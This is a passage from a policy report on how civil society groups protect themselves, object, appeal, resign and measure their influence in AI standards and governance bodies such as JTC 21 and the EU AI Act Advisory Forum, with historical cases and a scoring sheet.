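The dispute was about social media rules and involved no AI body, but it matters to members of those bodies because the same organisations often work on both subjects. Star Tribune's *US bars five Europeans it says pressured tech firms* reports that officials said they could add people to the list. The bans can also affect people already in the United States, where Ahmed lives. Two days after the announcement, a federal judge temporarily stopped officials from detaining him.

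Whistleblower and anti-SLAPP laws do not restrict a government's decisions about whom to admit to the country. The closest thing to a guarantee of entry is the 1947 agreement between the UN and the United States, which obliges the United States not to impede people the UN invites to its New York headquarters on official business. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance moves there in 2027. The United States has refused visas to some delegates, on security grounds among others, so a campaigner who expects trouble should ask early for both an official invitation and a remote speaking slot. Bodies without such a treaty can rely only on remote participation. A committee could also refuse to take final decisions at any meeting where the host government has shut out a member who has no working link to vote or object.

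### The critic whom no law covers

An unpaid expert from a small consumer group in Nairobi might join an international AI committee and say in an online meeting that a named American company's lending software wrongly refuses older applicants. SB 53 wouldn't protect her, because she isn't the company's employee. The EU's whistleblower rules cover volunteers, but she is criticising a product based on published research, not reporting a breach she discovered at work. The anti-SLAPP directive would help if the company sued her in a French court, for example, but not if it sued in Kenya or the United States. No statute requires the committee to keep inviting her after she criticises the company.

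In some cases, a critic's only protection is the body's own written rules. The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on public participation in environmental decisions, offers a model. It requires governments to ensure that people who use their rights under the treaty are not penalized, persecuted or harassed for it. Since 2022 the treaty has had a special rapporteur who can take up complaints quickly, before the victim has gone through the national courts.

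An AI body could adopt a smaller version. Its letter of appointment would state the length of the term, the grounds for removal and who decides on removal. Members would also have to notify a named outside person, such as a retired judge, before suing another member, demanding documents from her or cutting off her access over something she said in the body. A member company could still go ahead, since her statement might be false and damaging. But if the outside person found that the action was retaliation, the company's experts would lose their editing roles on the disputed clause until the retaliation stopped.

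## Objecting, appealing and leaving

A critic who is safe from reprisal may still lose the argument, in which case she can record her dissent, appeal inside the body, find a government to object for her, complain to an ombudsman or a court, protest in public or resign. It is usually better to start with the milder remedies, because an appeals panel or a ministry will want proof that she raised the point in time.

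### Minority statements

A minority statement doesn't change the text, but anyone who reads the text can also read the objection. It takes a few hours to write and is most useful when it is specific, because a general expression of disappointment gives readers nothing to act on. For example, a working group might delete a duty to measure wrongful refusals of credit. If the consumer expert records the clause, the wording she proposed and the dates on which she objected, a national committee has a reason to vote against the draft, and the Commission has a question to ask before citing it.

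Members of the AI Act Advisory Forum can record a dissent if its November 2026 rules kept that right, and members of the UN's Scientific Panel can publish one under their own names. The Forum has no known appeals panel, and an appeal would achieve little because the Forum's opinions don't bind the Commission. Outside groups don't vote in the UN's Global Dialogue, so they can't record a dissent and can only issue their own statements. They can't easily complain elsewhere, because the UN has no general ombudsman for outsiders and is immune from lawsuits in national courts.

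### Appeals in standards bodies

Under ANSI's *Essential Requirements*, American standards developers must answer a written objection with reasons and show unresolved objections to the voting members, who can then change their votes. Anyone directly and materially affected can also appeal to the developer against an action or a failure to act. If that appeal fails and the developer wants ANSI to approve the text as an American National Standard, the objector can take the case to ANSI's Board of Standards Review, and then to its Appeals Board.

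These appeals concern procedure. A tenants' association that loses a vote on a clause by 18 to 6 has no grounds for appeal if the committee considered its arguments properly. If the committee never circulated the association's objection, the association may win a new ballot, but the same 18 people can outvote it again.

In ISO and IEC, only national bodies can appeal, but they can raise technical matters as well as procedural ones, including risks to health, safety or the environment. A consumer group has to persuade its national standards organisation to appeal. National members are also the natural route for an appeal in CEN and CENELEC. A union expert in JTC 21 who thinks the convenor has wrongly declared consensus should therefore ask for her objection to be recorded in the minutes, then send that record to the organisation that nominated her.

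### The formal objection

Of the remedies discussed here, only a formal objection to a harmonised standard under Article 11 of the EU's Standardisation Regulation can directly remove a standard's legal effect. A member state or the European Parliament can object that a standard does not entirely satisfy the legal requirements it aims to cover. The objector sends the Commission a detailed explanation, and the Commission consults national officials or other experts before it decides. It can refuse or restrict a new citation of the standard, or keep, restrict or withdraw an existing one.

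The European Parliament has this right because it makes EU law on an equal footing with the member states' governments. Civil society organisations don't have it, so they need an ally that does. One sympathetic member of the Parliament isn't enough, because the right belongs to the Parliament as a whole. A national ministry is usually the more realistic ally, particularly if it also supervises the products concerned.

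The European Commission's *Notification system* web page, which announces objections, lists 43 between June 2013 and December 2025. They concern physical products such as toys, lifejackets and lawnmowers, and none concerns AI. Stakeholders have at least four weeks to comment, so a group that can't lodge an objection can still send evidence to support one.

The Commission's 2025 evaluation of the Regulation found the procedure lengthy, complex and inefficient, according to the Product Compliance Institute's *EU* (2025). Germany's experience shows how slow it can be. In December 2015 the Commission announced objections to ten standards for construction products, including two on storage tanks for heating oil and other hazardous liquids. Almost two years later it decided to keep both tank standards in the Official Journal. Germany sued, and in December 2020 the Court of Justice finally ruled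 against Germany.

If a decision took 23 months, as it did for Germany, a government that objected to EN 18286, the quality management standard, in January 2027 would wait until December 2028. By then the high-risk duties would have applied to hiring software for a year, and companies would have had the presumption of conformity throughout. An objection is therefore more useful before a standard is cited, which is still possible for the unfinished standards on datasets and bias.

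The grounds are also narrow. Since the AI Act doesn't define bias, a ministry would struggle to show that a standard had chosen the wrong definition. But the Act requires companies to examine their training data for possible biases. If the datasets standard exempted small datasets from this, a ministry could point to a clear gap and ask the Commission to exclude only the exemption clause from the citation.

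As Adach notes, the Commission's October 2026 proposal would repeal the whole 2012 Regulation, so consumer groups need to make sure its replacement keeps the objection procedure. They could also ask legislators to let the Annex III organisations start the procedure.

### Complaints, courts and protest

Any organisation registered in the EU can complain to the European Ombudsman for free, but only about an EU institution. A complaint can't change a clause, and the one about the AI standards, made in July 2025, wasn't decided until November 2026. Courts can do more but are harder to reach. A consumer association that wanted the EU courts to annul a citation would have to sue within about two months and normally show that the decision directly concerned it, which few could do. Someone harmed by a product has a better chance, because the national judge hearing the case can ask the Court of Justice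 whether the citation was valid.

Public protest is faster. When JTC 21's project leaders objected publicly to the accelerated procedure in October 2025, the committee's chair prepared a plan to address their concerns. The project leaders were hard to ignore because they were running the work. Members with less standing can also protest, but the committee's code of conduct limits naming others.

### What a resignation costs

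A group that resigns can no longer read drafts, question company engineers or warn its allies about a clause while there is time to change it. The convenor may give its seat to a friendlier group. But the group gets its time back and can speak freely again, and the body can no longer cite the group's membership as evidence of openness.

Some campaigners think this last effect justifies resignation even when the members are doing useful work. In July 2020 advocacy groups urged five members of Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, to demand real authority or "publicly step down", according to Accountable Tech's *Advocacy groups release open letter urging Facebook Oversight Board members* (2020). The board was not due to start work until late autumn, but the campaigners thought Facebook was already benefiting from its members' reputations.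 The members could reply that the board would be no stronger without them. The board began accepting cases that October.

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that members' complaints carry more weight when an organisation believes they might leave. The effect depends on how much the organisation needs them. The Advisory Forum could easily replace one of its 36 non-profits, since more than 700 candidates applied. If all 36 left and nobody replaced them, commercial members would make up 63 per cent of the remaining 138, on the earlier assumption of an equal split. The Commission would then struggle to claim that the forum had the balance Article 67 requires.

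### EFF and the Global Network Initiative, 2013

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) brings together technology companies, human rights groups, investors and academics to protect privacy and free expression. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, helped negotiate its principles and joined when it was founded in 2008. EFF resigned on 10 October 2013, after Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how far the agency's surveillance reached into internet companies.

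In its letter, EFF (2013) explained that the companies could not discuss the secret orders they received, so it could no longer sign joint statements that relied on what they said about the security of their products. It doubted that even independent audits would uncover interference under such orders. EFF credited GNI with making companies more aware of censorship and surveillance, and offered to keep working with it from outside.

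GNI thanked EFF and replied that government secrecy made its work more important than ever, according to Computerworld's *NSA surveillance revelations prompt EFF resignation from Global Network Initiative*. It noted that it had just admitted six new members and observers. Six weeks later it signed an open letter to the leaders of Congress calling for surveillance reform, according to its *Civil Society Groups and Tech Companies Call for Surveillance Reform* (2013). In January 2014 it published its assessments of Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, audits that EFF no longer trusted.

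EFF's departure probably did not cause the call for reform, since GNI had been asking governments for more openness before EFF left. GNI could not have won EFF back by changing its own rules, because EFF was waiting for the US government to reform its surveillance. But resigning did protect EFF from vouching for facts it could not check. New York University's Center for Business and Human Rights left GNI in 2016 over problems that GNI could have fixed. *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership* (Labowitz and Posner, 2016) says the center's directors wanted a credible way to evaluate companies and found too little interest among GNI's board and members in dealing with such questions.

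### The facial recognition walkout, 2015

In December 2013 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, announced talks on a voluntary but enforceable privacy code for companies that use facial recognition. Consumer and privacy groups took part from the first meeting in February 2014. By June 2015 they had reduced their demands to a question of principle, whether companies should ever need people's permission to identify them. According to Alvaro Bedoya of Georgetown University, the groups first proposed a general consent rule with exceptions and then a narrower rule, and the companies accepted neither.

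Nine advocates, including those from EFF and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), withdrew together on 16 June. In a statement published by EFF (2015), they wrote that people should be able to walk down a street without unknown companies tracking them and identifying them by name. They hoped their withdrawal would lead people to reassess multistakeholder talks as a way of protecting privacy. Susan Grant of the Consumer Federation of America argued in *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw* (Grant, 2015) that companies had no reason to agree to anything that might constrain their business.

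Next TV's *Consumer Groups Opt Out of Facial Recognition Talks* reports that NTIA was "disappointed" but said many participants wanted to continue. A year later, on 15 June 2016, the remaining participants agreed on a document. NTIA's *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Facial Recognition Use* sets out general guidelines that companies may apply as they see fit. The enforceable code had become a list of things companies "should" do or are "encouraged" to do, and it doesn't ask them to get consent before using someone's face. Trade associations praised the document, but the critics replied in U.S. PIRG's *So-called Multi-Stakeholder Process Was Skewed To Business* (2016) that its one merit was to strengthen the case for legislation.

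The walkout probably weakened the document's details, since nobody as determined was left to argue over the wording. Staying would have been less likely to win the groups a rule on consent, which they had failed to get in 16 months. They also got a minority statement without staying to the end. NTIA's *Privacy Multistakeholder Process*, the official page on the talks, lists their final statement beside those of the trade associations. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which had also walked out, submitted its own.

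Laws had more effect than the talks. A 2008 Illinois law required companies to get consent before collecting face scans, and Facebook later paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit brought under it.

### Access Now and the Partnership on AI, 2020

Large technology companies, including Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, founded the Partnership on AI (PAI) in 2016 as a non-profit with its own staff, to study and recommend good practice in AI. Companies paid to set it up and still help to fund it, alongside foundations. The founders wanted a board divided equally between companies and others, and in 2017 they filled its first six independent seats. One went to Carol Rose of the ACLU and another to Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI and now the head of Anthropic. OpenAI was a non-profit at the time, but a body that reserves seats for independent members should review their independence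 when their employers change.

Access Now joined the Partnership on AI (PAI) in 2019, writing in *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that it hoped to help create and enforce ways of holding companies accountable. It resigned in October 2020. In its letter, it described "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" in PAI and said that it had not seen PAI change the companies' attitudes. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance and had concluded that PAI would never support one.

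VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020) reports the reply of Terah Lyons, then PAI's executive director. She said that changing an industry takes time, PAI's programmes had been running for only two years, and companies had already made some incremental changes. She mentioned Facebook and Microsoft's part in a contest to detect deepfakes but would not name the companies that had worked with PAI on fairness. On facial recognition, she said PAI was not always in the best position to take a stance.

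Non-profits and other civic groups made up more than half of PAI's 100-plus members, so Access Now's complaint can't have been about their number. PAI's staff wrote its position papers and rarely disclosed which members had contributed. Outsiders couldn't tell whether Access Now agreed with a paper, even though its membership lent the paper some credibility.

Membership in PAI did not stop the ACLU, Amnesty International and EFF from leading or supporting campaigns to ban facial recognition. EFF had left GNI over secrecy seven years earlier, but it could evidently belong to PAI without vouching for anything it couldn't check. The companies also changed course for reasons outside PAI. Amazon and Microsoft announced temporary halts to selling facial recognition to American police in June 2020, during mass protests against racism.

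PAI survived the resignation. Rebecca Finlay, its chief executive since 2021, co-led a session on safe and trustworthy AI at the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026. Just before the Dialogue, in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026), she called for shared scientific foundations and criticised the image of heads of state and technology executives deciding AI's future together. PAI has thus kept access to governments that few of its members could get on their own, but this doesn't show that it changes what companies do.

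### Organising outside

The same month, after the ITU launched its AI for Good Global Commission without civil society members, Access Now announced an event called "Not AI for Good" for the following week. Giulio Coppi, its senior humanitarian officer, told Stokel-Walker that the official summit had been spent "listening to what the industry say 'good' means".

The organisers of a counter-event choose the agenda and speakers and need nobody's permission to publish, but officials and engineers who attend only official meetings will not be there. Outside groups that meet after the summit can criticise its results but not change them. If they met a month before the summit, they could agree on replacement wording and ask friendly delegations to propose it. This would suit the 2027 Geneva summit, provided the Swiss organisers release a draft declaration in time.

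A civil society group can also hold an outside event without resigning from the committee. A coalition can split the work, with one member sitting on the committee and another campaigning in public. The inside member needs to follow the committee's confidentiality rules, or it may lose its seat over its colleagues' campaign.

### Deciding in advance when to leave

None of the three bodies closed or gave in when its critics left. A group should therefore expect resignation to free its own name and time, and treat any concession as a bonus. Because the staff who attend meetings grow attached to the access, the group's governing board should set the conditions before it accepts the seat:

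1. Name one provision without which the group will not support the result, in terms that a stranger could check against a draft.
2. Set a date for the check, preferably when a particular draft is due.
3. List the access the group can't do without, such as drafts, members' affiliations and the right to publish.
4. Decide what the group would do with the time if it left.

If the provision is missing on that date, the group first uses its remaining remedies, such as a minority statement or a request to a ministry. If these fail, it leaves, unless what it learns from the meetings is still worth the time. It should leave sooner if it loses the access on its list, because it can no longer tell what it is supporting. Alternatively, it can stay as an observer and ask the convenor to remove its name from the document.

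For example, a trade union might join talks on hiring software and decide that companies must agree to tell applicants, in at least one situation, that software is rating them. It plans to check this in the first full draft, due after six months. The advocates in the facial recognition talks applied a very similar test, but only after 16 months. Applying it at six months might have spared them up to ten months of meetings.

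The union has to choose how much of this to reveal. If it announces the provision, companies will know what they must concede to keep the union from leaving, but they may concede nothing more. The union could instead announce the provision as one of several demands without saying which one would make it leave. Before signing, it should also get written confirmation that it can explain a resignation publicly and that the body will remove its name from the membership list.

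## Checking whether participation changed the result

A group deciding whether to stay in a body needs to know if its presence changes anything, and attendance figures can't show that. More than 100 people took part in JTC 21's plenary meeting in February 2024, according to the inclusiveness newsletter that ETUC edits. ETUC counted more than 150 that June and reported about 200 in November 2025. Attendance had roughly doubled, but a larger committee can still ignore a trade union.

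The newsletter's account of the June meeting also described civil society organisations as "significantly present", with reports from ANEC, Equinet, ETUC, ForHumanity and SBS. Only three of the five were civil society organisations, since SBS represents small firms and Equinet represents public bodies. Presenting a report means only that an organisation was heard, and finding out whether the committee then wrote anything differently requires reading the text.

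### Four methods and their limits

Every method has to allow for luck. The political theorist Brian Barry pointed out in 1980 that people often get what they want because others with more power want it too. If a consumer group asks for a stricter clause on data quality and several large insurers want the same clause, the group may get it even if no one listened to the group.

Comparing successive drafts shows what changed and roughly when, but not who was responsible. It also misses whatever happened before the first draft. Kris Shrishak told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions, so companies that already have an internal policy can decide how the text frames the issue. A comparison can also overstate success, because a clause may gain the words "fair" and "inclusive" while companies that follow it do nothing new.

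Tracing each comment to its outcome gives more detail. In standards work, commenters usually label each comment as general, technical or editorial. Suppose a trade union files 20 comments and the working group accepts nine, or 45 per cent. Six of the nine are editorial, such as corrected cross-references. The other three are technical, but the German and French committees had also asked for two of them. That leaves one substantive change that only the union requested, and the editor might have made it without the comment.

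A trace can also miss influence. A company may drop a plan to weaken a clause because it expects the union's expert to fight it, and the logs won't show this because the company never made the proposal. If CEN-CENELEC's accelerated procedure holds enquiry comments over for the next version, an evaluator should also count them as undecided, even if the experts agree with them.

ETUC could now do such a trace itself. Its AI task force met on 13 June 2025 to prepare joint comments on the draft standards for risk management and quality management, according to CEN and CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*. The quality management standard has since been published as EN 18286, so ETUC can compare its comments with the working group's decisions and the final text.

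Interviews can uncover motives, but people tend to exaggerate their own part, so a claim of influence is more convincing when an opponent or an official makes it. David Filip's remark that Philippe Saint-Aubin of ETUC had helped to shape the roadmap of Filip's working group is better evidence than the same remark from Saint-Aubin would be. A good interviewer would ask a company's engineers which clause they gave up and who persuaded them.

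For the doctoral thesis *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025), Gornet analysed 436 AI ethics charters and interviewed experts from JTC 21. Experts from large companies tended to work in teams, while academics and civil society experts were often frustrated by the struggle to find time and money for the work. This is good evidence of unequal conditions, but it doesn't show how much influence each group had, since an exhausted volunteer may have won an important clause. Gornet finished updating the thesis in March 2025, before the accelerated procedure and before ANEC trained its nine consumer experts.

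Gornet also found that standards bodies keep their texts general to avoid hard choices about values. She warns that JTC 21's trustworthiness framework may largely repeat existing ethical and legal requirements. Critics could get many wording changes into such a text without adding any duties.

The closest thing to an experiment is comparing similar bodies with different rules. JTC 21 may have accidentally made such a comparison possible. The whole working group agreed on the draft of EN 18286, while the boards wanted a small group of experts to finish six other drafts. Someone with access to the logs could compare the share of civil society's technical comments that were kept under each procedure. But the boards chose the most delayed drafts, which may have been late because their subjects were the most disputed. A lower share in those drafts might therefore be due to their subjects rather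 than the procedure.

Two factory safety programmes in the clothing industry can be compared to check whether union participation changed the result. Both started within months of the 2013 collapse of the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, which killed more than 1,100 people. The Accord's members were mostly European brands, and trade unions held half the seats on its steering committee. North American companies set up the Alliance, which had no unions as members. By the end of 2018, each programme reported that factories had fixed roughly nine in ten of the hazards its inspectors had found.

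Judged by repair rates, the unions' seats seem to have made little difference. But the two programmes covered different, though overlapping, sets of factories, and each counted its own repairs. Repair rates also don't capture the unions' power to enforce the Accord, which was legally binding. The unions took two brands to arbitration, and one settled for $2.3 million.

Political scientists use two tests that suit all four methods. In a hoop test, the evaluator looks for evidence that must exist if the claim is true. For example, the group must have made its request before the change, and the drafters must have known about it. A claim that fails this test is almost certainly wrong, but many false claims pass it. In a smoking-gun test, the evaluator looks for evidence that would be hard to explain if the claim were false, such as the group's own unusual wording in the text or an official's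 note that gives its argument as the reason.

### Fundamental rights in the general-purpose AI code

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice suits these methods because the chairs published three drafts before the final text. Its chapter on safety applies to the most powerful models, which the AI Act classes as having "systemic risk". The table follows the duty to assess the risk of discrimination.

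| Version | Date | What the developer had to do |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | Treat large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | The same |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Consider discrimination only as one of several additional risks |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | Consider risks to fundamental rights when identifying systemic risks, but always assess only four other named risks |

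The four named risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Suppose many recruiters use a model that systematically ranks job applicants from one ethnic group lower. Under the second draft, its developer would have had to assess this as a systemic risk. Under the third, the developer could have left it out fairly easily. Under the final code, the developer must consider it but can conclude that it isn't systemic. The developer must then tell the AI Office how it identified the risks, so officials can at least challenge the conclusion.

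CDT Europe, which now supplies the Advisory Forum's non-commercial co-chair, criticised the third draft of the code for moving discrimination from the compulsory risks to the optional ones, and wanted it moved back. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, wanted the code to protect access to reliable information and withdrew from the talks in March 2025. Later that month, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act told the Commission that making such risks optional was dangerous and undemocratic.

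The groups' claim to have changed the code passes the hoop test, because they objected before the final version and the chairs could hardly have missed the protest. But no public evidence confirms the claim. The final code lists five broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. These come from the Act's definition of systemic risk, so lawyers could have insisted on them without any campaign. The parliamentarians had also asked for much the same thing and had more power over the Commission.

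The groups can therefore claim some credit for the partial recovery after March 2025. They probably kept the issue under discussion and helped the parliamentarians make their case, but they can't claim to have caused the change alone. They also did not get their main demand, because discrimination is still not among the risks that every developer must assess.

The same caution applies to claims about the companies' influence. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* argues that large technology companies fought hard against rules on the most advanced models and weakened those rules. The companies' private workshops with the chairs make this plausible. But the Act says that systemic risks must be specific to the capabilities of the most powerful models, and much weaker models discriminate too. So the chairs might have moved discrimination to the optional list even without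 lobbying.

Campaigners could find better evidence by asking the Commission for all the comments on the third draft. The AI Office ran the process and received the comments itself, so it can't easily reply that it doesn't hold them, as it did about JTC 21's minutes. A distinctive proposal in the comments that later appeared in the final code would be much stronger evidence than the dates.

### The rejection of ISO/IEC 42001

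Civil society influence is harder to find in the Commission's ruling that ISO/IEC 42001 could not support Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires a quality management system. The ruling suited consumer and labour groups because it kept the drafting in Europe, but nobody has shown that they asked for it.

In March 2024, JTC 21 still planned to submit ISO/IEC 42001 for adoption as a European standard. Smith, who edited the standard that replaced it for Article 17, writes that in May 2024 the AI Office pointed to gaps between ISO/IEC 42001 and the final text of the Act. At its plenary in June, the committee started a project for a separate quality management standard "for regulatory purposes". By 31 August, the committee's internal dashboard, which ETUC published in the newsletter, included a note that the Commission would not harmonise ISO/IEC 42001.

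The closest known civil society argument from before the ruling is ETUC's April 2024 objection to a proposed ISO standard on technology in human resources (ETUC, 2024). ETUC argued that nothing required the ISO committee to align its standards with the AI Act, and that the resulting standard could set a lower level of protection. The same argument would apply to ISO/IEC 42001, but ETUC did not mention that standard.

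Other groups made broader objections. *AI Trustworthiness*, by the consumer organisation ANEC, criticises the trend towards single global standards because powerful companies play a large part in the international committees, while consumers and civil society play little. In the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Chiara Giovannini & Liz Coll, ANEC*, ANEC adds that many standards for Europe are set internationally. *The role of standards and standardisation processes in the EU's Artificial Intelligence*, by the digital rights network EDRi, criticises industry's dominance of the European standards bodies. None of these documents is known to ask for ISO/IEC 42001 to be rejected for Article 17.

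The European Commission had its own reasons. Besides the different definition of risk, it told the Ombudsman that the two management systems had different overall aims. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the JRC, the Commission's research centre, explains that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisations using AI, whereas the Act protects individuals. The brief came out after the AI Office had given its view, so it can't have caused that view, but it cites earlier work on the same point. Smith adds a technical reason, which is that a harmonised standard can't let providers choose from a list of controls, as ISO/IEC 42001 does.

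The dashboard shows that Belgium voted against activating the project to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, but not why. Belgian unions or consumer groups are unlikely to have controlled the vote, because such groups had trouble joining the national standards body. In the same April newsletter, ETUC reported that Belgian environmental, social and consumer organisations had written to their minister to complain about the body's membership fee.

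The claim that civil society caused the ruling therefore barely passes the hoop test. ETUC made a related argument a month earlier, but there is no public evidence that the AI Office considered it, and the Office had sufficient reasons without it. The ruling would probably have been the same without any civil society group on the committee.

Someone who wants to test this could ask the Commission for the AI Office's 2024 assessment of ISO/IEC 42001 and any correspondence about it. Civil society may also have had an effect earlier, while legislators were writing the Act. They added its harm-based definition of risk after the Commission's original proposal, but product safety law already offered a model for it. To find out whether campaigners influenced the definition, an evaluator would have to compare drafts of the Act rather than drafts of the standard.

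### From the text to companies' behaviour

A group may clearly cause a change to a document that then has no effect outside it. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared what guidance recommends with what companies do. They analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including governments, intergovernmental bodies and civil society groups. The documents gave five main reasons for involving stakeholders: sharing decision power, understanding a system's social setting, anticipating risks, building understanding and trust, and allowing public scrutiny.

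Kallina and colleagues then surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them for about an hour each. Companies involved stakeholders mainly for commercial reasons, such as improving a product for customers or complying with rules. This involvement largely failed to deliver the benefits described in the guidance, and commercial incentives discouraged companies from doing more.

The sample was not representative. The researchers recruited 99 of the 130 through a paid survey platform and most of the others through their own online networks, and the interviewees volunteered. The study also concerns product development, not committees that write rules, but it still matters for EN 18286 because CEN's enquiry draft included an annex on consulting interested parties about fundamental rights. If the final standard encourages such consultation, a company selling hiring software might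 interview the recruiters who buy it and never speak to a rejected applicant. A consumer group that had worked for the annex would then have changed the standard without changing how applicants are treated.

Multistakeholder initiatives in other industries had this problem long before AI. *Not Fit-for-Purpose*, a 2020 review, examined 40 international initiatives that set standards for companies in areas such as mining, farming and clothing. Only 13 per cent included affected people in their governing bodies. MSI Integrity, the non-profit that published the review after studying such initiatives for a decade, concluded that they had not been effective at holding companies to account, protecting people from abuse or giving victims a remedy. It still saw some value in them as places for dialogue and experiment.

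Defenders of the initiatives replied that they were never meant to replace governments, and that lumping 40 different schemes together hid the better ones. They also argued that a review of rules and governance can't show what would have happened in the mines and factories without them. This last objection is fair, but it also means an initiative can't claim credit for improvements that companies might have made anyway. MSI Integrity's finding of little evidence of impact is therefore better supported than a claim that the initiatives had no impact. After a decade, though, it is reasonable to expect the people who run them to have collected evidence of their impact.

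### A scoring sheet

In the following sheet, an indicator scores two points if public evidence clearly meets it, one if the evidence partly does, and zero if there is no such evidence. A dash means it is too early to judge or there is nothing to test. The scores describe both bodies as of early December 2026.

| Indicator | JTC 21 | Advisory Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can compare a draft with the final text | 1: only the enquiry draft and the published standard, both on sale | –: no known opinion yet |
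| Commenters can read the decision on each comment and the reason | 1: comment tables exist, but reasons may be missing | –: nothing to comment on yet |
| Objectors get a written reply | 1: committees have undertaken to answer Annex III organisations' opinions | 0: no known duty to answer |
| The body takes up a subject that a civil society group proposed | 1: the Inclusiveness task group, which ETUC proposed with SBS, deals with procedure | 0: the AI Office presented the topics in November |
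| A named clause changed as a group had asked | 0: no known example in the AI Act standards | –: no text yet |
| That clause sets a duty that a stranger could check | –: no clause to test | –: no text yet |
| An opponent or official confirms the group's part | 0: no known example in the AI Act standards | –: no text yet |

JTC 21 gets four of 12 possible points, all for openness and procedure. The Forum gets none out of four, but two indicators are too few to judge a body that elected its co-chairs in November. Evaluators should keep the results separate from the procedural points, because a body could answer every comment without changing anything.

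A zero means only that nobody has published the evidence. ANEC had experts on EN 18286 from the beginning and could probably improve JTC 21's score by publishing a single page. The page would need to show one clause from the enquiry draft, the change ANEC requested, the published wording, and a statement from an official or company expert who agrees to be named. If the new wording sets a duty that a regulator can check, the page would provide evidence for three of the indicators.

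The first fair chance to assess the Forum will come with its first annual report. Until then, members can keep a dated list of what they ask for, whom they ask and what the Commission already planned to do. Without a record of the Commission's plans, they may later take credit for a decision that officials had made before the meeting.
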